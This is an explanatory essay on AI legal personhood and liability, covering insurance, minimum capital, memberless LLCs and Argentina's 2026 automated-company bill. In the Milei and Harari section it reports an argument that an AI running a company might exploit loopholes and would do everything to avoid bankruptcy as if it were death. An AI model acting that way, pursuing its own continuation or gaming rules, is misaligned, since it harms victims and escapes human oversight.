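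### Less personhood for more autonomous systems

Many scholars would give AI systems more rights and duties as they become more autonomous. In the handbook chapter *Legal Personhood and AI* (2024), Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, objects that this could shield developers and users from liability for the systems that are hardest to control. She would instead give systems fewer rights and duties the more autonomous, aware or intentional they are.

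The forum post *Examining Batenka’s [sic] Legal Personhood Framework for Models* illustrates the difference with two attacks on a power grid. In the first, a model tells a user how to bring the grid down, and in the second, an autonomous system does so on its own. According to the post, the developer would be liable only for the first attack under the usual scale, and only for the second under Banteka's.

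Her approach would give developers a strong reason to test autonomous systems before release. But if the post describes her approach correctly, it would also protect developers of simpler systems from liability, and people harmed by those systems need compensation just as much. The inversion is necessary only if personhood releases the developer from liability. Under concurrent liability, a victim could sue the developer however autonomous the system was.

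Such a rule would probably have to come from a legislature. In earlier research, Banteka examined 53 American court decisions on whether artificial entities were legal persons. The courts most often looked for a basis in statute or asked whether the entity could sue and be sued, and they hardly ever considered autonomy. She concluded that existing case law did not support AI personhood and that legislators should hesitate before creating it. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor also think, in *AI as Legal Persons*, that courts are unlikely to grant the status without explicit legislation. Courts are therefore unlikely to create a liability shield by accident, and lawmakers who create AI persons can specify who else must pay.

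### When the owner has disappeared

The same forum post raises the question of who would be liable if an AI system's developer were unknown or had gone bankrupt long ago. An owner can disappear too. Suppose a company sets up an AI agent to sell services online, pays for its computing in advance and then dissolves. The agent keeps trading, has $200,000 under its control and does $5 million of harm.

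Today the victim could sue the developer if the agent was defective or the developer had been careless. Otherwise there may be nobody left to sue. An English court can restore a dissolved company to the register so that a victim can sue it, but this helps little if the company has no assets or insurance.

Chopra and White's suggestion to treat the agent as its user's representative does not help when there is no user. Teubner's rule for individual agents fails for the same reason, although a risk pool could still pay. Solum's insurance would work if the agent or someone else had kept paying the premiums and the policy covered the harm. If the agent owned property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, the victim could at least collect the $200,000.

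The case for making an AI person a defendant is strongest when the agent has been abandoned, because the AI person then replaces no one who could have paid. Even then, personhood is not the only way to recover money. Courts already allow some claims against a thing, such as a ship, when its owner is unknown or out of reach, without treating the thing as a person. A legislature could allow similar claims against the accounts and computers the agent uses.

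Either solution could tempt an owner to disappear on purpose. A company that expected its agent to cause $5 million of harm might leave $200,000 behind and dissolve. The Law Commission points out that English companies receive limited liability only if they register, file annual accounts and name the people who control them, and it expects AI persons with owners would need something similar. A register would help victims find the people behind an agent, but the law would also have to stop those people from leaving without first providing enough money or insurance.

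## Capital, insurance and companies run by AI

A victim can collect from an AI person only what it owns or what an insurer pays on its behalf. Lawyers and legislators have suggested several ways to fund compensation for people harmed by AI systems, and most of them work whether or not the systems are legal persons.

### Minimum capital

A law could require every AI person to start with a minimum amount of money. Some countries already require this of companies. A standard German private company, for example, needs €25,000, but it may spend it on its business.

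An AI person would therefore need a reserve that it could not spend. In the earlier example of a 1% yearly chance of $5 million in harm, the reserve would have to exceed $2 million for the $20,000 precaution to be worth buying.

An AI system would need legal personhood to hold capital in its own name, because only a legal person can own anything. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) quotes Hadfield and Koh (2025), who wrote that AI agents that could be sued would need assets a court could seize. A maker could provide the same security without personhood by placing the money in a trust for victims.

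### The Roman peculium

Under Roman law, a master could let a slave, who was not a legal person, manage and trade with a fund called the peculium. The fund legally belonged to the master because the slave could own nothing. If the slave ran up a debt, the creditor could sue the master, but usually for no more than the value of the peculium, minus what the slave owed the master, plus whatever the master had gained from the deal. A master who had authorised the deal or put the slave in charge of a business owed the full amount.

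Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal scholar, has suggested a digital peculium for robots that trade, a fund whose value would cap the owner's debts on the robot's contracts. This would shield the owner from further liability on those contracts without making the robot a legal person.

The peculium is a poor model for injury liability. When a slave stole or damaged something, the master had to pay the damages or hand over the slave, regardless of how much the peculium was worth. An owner who had to hand over an AI system would lose little if they kept a copy.

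### Insurance, funds and registers

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution listed five other options before it came to electronic persons:

- **59(a):** compulsory insurance for certain categories of robots, which producers or owners would buy, as car owners do
- **59(b):** a compensation fund that would do more than pay for uninsured harm
- **59(c):** limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund or jointly bought insurance
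- **59(d):** a choice between one fund for all autonomous robots and one for each category, and between a single fee at the time of sale and regular payments
- **59(e):** an EU register in which anyone dealing with a robot could look up its fund, the fund's limits for property damage and the contributors.

None of these requires the robot to be a legal person. Under a British act of 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must pay the victim, and can then recover the money from whoever else is liable, such as the manufacturer. Solum's AI trustee would need personhood to buy a policy in its own name, but its maker or user could buy one for the same risk. Robots could also be registered without personhood, as cars and ships are. A register would not itself compensate victims, but it would help them find someone who could.

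Under 59(c), the shield would come from paying into the fund. The United States has a similar arrangement for vaccines. A tax on each dose funds compensation for vaccine injuries, and the statute that created the scheme protects manufacturers from many lawsuits. The Parliament's shield would probably have been narrower than 59(c) alone suggests, because the resolution opposed limits on compensation for harm other than property damage, and 59(e) mentions limits only for property damage.

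Insurance would cover only part of the victim's loss in the $5 million example. If the law required the AI person to carry $3 million of cover, the victim would collect that sum plus the AI person's own $200,000, and would still be short $1.8 million.

The effect on the maker depends on how the insurer sets the premium. A premium that only covered the expected payout would be 1% of $3 million, or $30,000 a year. If the AI person alone is liable and the maker pays the premium, the precaution costs the maker $20,000 and saves it an expected loss of $2,000 from the AI person's fund, so it is worth buying only if the premium falls by more than $18,000. An insurer could lower the premium by that much if it checked that the maker had taken the precaution and knew that this removed the risk. Charging every maker the same premium would give this one no reason to take the precaution.

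If the maker is liable alongside the AI person, it also owes the missing $1.8 million. The maker's expected uninsured loss is then $20,000, the same as the price of the precaution, so even a small discount would make the precaution worthwhile.

A compensation fund has the same weakness if everyone pays the same contribution. The single fee at sale in 59(d) would be especially weak, because it could not rise if the maker later became careless. Insurers may also be unwilling to cover AI, so a legislature that makes insurance compulsory has to make sure it is available. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

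### Bayern's company without members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an AI system can already get most of the benefits of personhood by controlling a limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business. Brensing summarises the reasoning: the statutes on forming an LLC do not explicitly require a human to act. Bayern's method has four steps:

1. A human registers an LLC and becomes its only member, as American law calls the owners of an LLC.
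2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which the company must do whatever the AI system decides.
3. She transfers the software, computers and money that the system needs to the company.
4. She withdraws, and the company continues with no members.

The AI system would still not be a legal person, but it would control a company, which is one. No human would have to take part in running the company.

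The fourth step is the doubtful one. Under a model act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replies that an operating agreement could override this rule, because the act does not list it among the rules that an agreement cannot change. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that this misreads the statutes, which assume that an LLC has members. Delaware's statute defines an LLC as having at least one. A judge would probably be reluctant to let a contract remove everyone who could answer for the company, and no court is known to have approved an LLC without members. A variant avoids the problem by having two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member.

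If Bayern's method worked, a victim could pursue the company's assets and would have no owner to sue. The founder would still be liable for carelessness in releasing the system, but the victim would have to find her. Idaho's ban on AI personhood would not prevent this, because it does not affect the personhood of companies. Ohio's bill might, because it would forbid AI systems to manage a company.

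### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted much of Bayern's legal argument and found it alarming. He used the term "algorithmic entities" for companies and other legal entities that no human controls. He expected them to do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody the state can punish is a particular advantage. A company would also give an algorithm a legal identity, so it could trade without revealing that it was an algorithm.

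LoPucki doubted that any one government could stop this. American states compete for incorporations because they earn fees from them, and a company can move its registration from one state to another. If one state prohibited algorithmic entities, another could accept them.

This competition threatens claims against a company's owners more than product-defect claims against developers. American courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to decide whether owners must pay a company's debts, so a permissive state could protect owners across the country. But a court deciding whether a developer sold a defective product generally applies the law of the place where the injury happened or of another state closely connected with it, so incorporating elsewhere does not remove that claim.

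Brensing thinks rules requiring companies to disclose the humans who own or control them have partly addressed LoPucki's concerns. In the United States, these rules now do less than he suggests, because the Treasury exempted American-formed companies from federal ownership reporting in March 2025. Brensing proposes that AI systems run operating companies under a holding company that humans control and that bears ultimate liability. That would help victims only if the holding company had money and had agreed to pay despite its limited liability.

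### Argentina's company bill

Argentina is openly competing to attract AI ventures. In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the companies act of 1972. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes the planned "non-human corporation" as one that could exist without shareholders.

Article 1 of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's draft *Ley General de Sociedades*, dated 28 May, defines a company as one or more persons who commit contributions to a lawful activity. An AI system could not be a member because the bill does not make it a person. Another company could be the member, so several companies may stand between the original company and any human member. Under article 3, the company is the legal person.

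Article 14 creates the "automated company", which does business through AI agents or other autonomous systems and needs no staff for ordinary operations. Its name must include the word *Automatizada*. The company is liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause. The article does not mention fault, so a victim might not have to prove that anyone was careless. It also does not make the company the only party liable.

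Suppose an automated company with $200,000 runs the AI system from the example, and the system causes $5 million of harm. The victim can collect the $200,000 from the company. The remaining $4.8 million could come from three sources.

Article 18 gives the members limited liability. A court could pierce the veil under article 3 if someone had used the company to break the law, act in bad faith or frustrate other people's rights. The victim would not have to prove an intent to defraud, so the test is easier to meet than the one in Ohio's bill. But article 3 requires courts to apply it narrowly, and it does not list a company's lack of money as a ground for piercing the veil. Members and controllers who took part in the wrong remain personally liable according to their involvement and knowledge.

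Article 88 requires directors to be humans or legal persons, and under article 92 a legal person serving as director must appoint a human to do the job. Directors may let AI systems make decisions, but under article 102 the directors remain liable and must configure and supervise the systems. Article 112 preserves outsiders' claims for direct losses. However, article 101 makes directors liable only for fault, and they do not guarantee the company's debts. If a director supervised the system properly and it did harm anyway, the victim could not collect from the director.

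The articles on automated companies do not mention outside developers, so they neither release developers from liability nor add to their duties. Argentina's consumer protection law already makes producers and suppliers liable for harm to consumers from a defective or dangerous product. A developer that also owned the automated company would have limited liability as its owner but not as the producer.

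The shield is therefore the ordinary protection that company law gives owners. Argentine business owners already have it and could use AI systems in their companies today, but the bill would make it cheaper to get. Current law requires a simplified share company, a form designed for small businesses, to have capital of at least two monthly minimum wages. Article 30 of the bill would let members set the capital freely. Neither the general rules on capital nor those on automated companies require a reserve or insurance.

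People dealing with an automated company would also struggle to judge whether it could pay. Article 7 makes the company's registration file public and free to consult, but excludes accounts and other financial information. By contrast, the register in paragraph 59(e) of the European resolution would have let people see the funds backing each robot.

### Autonomous organisations in the bill

Articles 258 to 262 go further than article 14. They cover decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are governed wholly or partly by software rules, often on a blockchain. A DAO would use its own assets to pay its debts and compensate for any harm, including harm its software caused automatically.

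A company run by AI would need at least one human legal representative. But under articles 257 and 262, that person is liable only for intentional harm, abuse of powers, or violations of the law, the company's rules or its instructions. These articles don't list ordinary carelessness, which is enough to make a director liable under article 101. A victim might argue that careless supervision violates the general law, and a court would have to decide.

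A DAO also needs a promoter, who signs the founding document and sets the organisation up. The promoter's unlimited liability, which The Next Web cites as one of the human safeguards in the bill, is a weak safeguard. Article 262 applies it only to debts from forming and registering the DAO, and releases the promoter from them once the DAO is registered and takes them over. It would not cover a $5 million claim that arose a year later.

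### Milei and Harari

The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan in the *Financial Times* in June 2026. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, he argued that an AI system running a company might take risks or exploit loopholes that would deter a human executive, because it does not fear prison as humans do. He also warned of powerful organisations with no human decision-maker directly responsible for what they did.

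Milei replied on 18 June in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that personhood gives an organisation its own assets and gathers its legal relationships in one place. If AI companies are riskier than others, he wrote, it matters even more to know which assets back them. He would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection.

Today, a victim can often sue the person or company that uses the AI system, and a company may have far more money than a new subsidiary. Milei's argument would be a good one if victims had no such protection. It also depends on the automated company having a net worth, which the bill does not ensure. A law that required a reserve or insurance would fit his reasoning better than his bill does.

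Milei also saw a contradiction in Harari's argument. Harari had written that prison cannot deter an AI system, but also that such a system would do everything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it. Milei concluded that AI-run firms might be more cautious than human ones. Nobody knows whether they would be, and bankruptcy need not be like death for an AI system whose owner can run another copy in a new company.

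He added that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron, the American energy firm that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. But Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, went to prison, which is the sanction Harari had in mind.

The bill answers part of Harari's objection, because an ordinary automated company would have directors who would have to supervise its AI systems. His objection is stronger against DAOs, whose representatives have less to fear from being careless. It also applies to simplified share companies, which could be automated too, because their members may design the management structure and the general rules on directors apply only where the members have not agreed otherwise.

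### Changes and a rival bill

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the plan in the Senate on 24 June, saying there was no reason to think that such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The company lawyer Ricardo Nissen told a Senate committee on 11 August that the whole bill served only to limit business owners' liability (Senado de la Nación, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*). His claim is too sweeping, given articles 101 and 102, but the complaint is fair because the bill offers limited liability without requiring capital.

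Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, then announced an amendment that would require a human or a legal person to be responsible for each automated company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concluded on 20 August that companies with no human involvement were now ruled out. How much the amendment helps victims will depend on its wording. If the responsible person must only supervise the AI system, the amendment adds little to article 102. If that person must pay whatever the company cannot, it would remove much of the liability shield, provided the person has the money.

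On 27 September, while the bill was still before Congress, EFE's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported that experts feared Argentina would become a testing ground for impunity.

A rival bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, is the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*. It would also give automated companies personhood and limited liability, but with more conditions. Companies above a certain size or level of risk would have to insure against harm caused by their systems. Regulators could require minimum capital, a guarantee or insurance for risky activities such as finance and health care. Companies could choose to enter critical AI systems in a register, and if a company kept its entry up to date, its responsible human would be presumed to have been diligent.

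Every automated company would need such a human living in Argentina. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, the bill would suspend limited liability for debts that arose during the vacancy, and the directors and members who had tolerated the vacancy would owe those debts personally. This would discourage owners from abandoning an AI system that was still trading. The bill leaves the amount of insurance to later regulations, so no one can yet tell how much of a $5 million claim the policy would pay.
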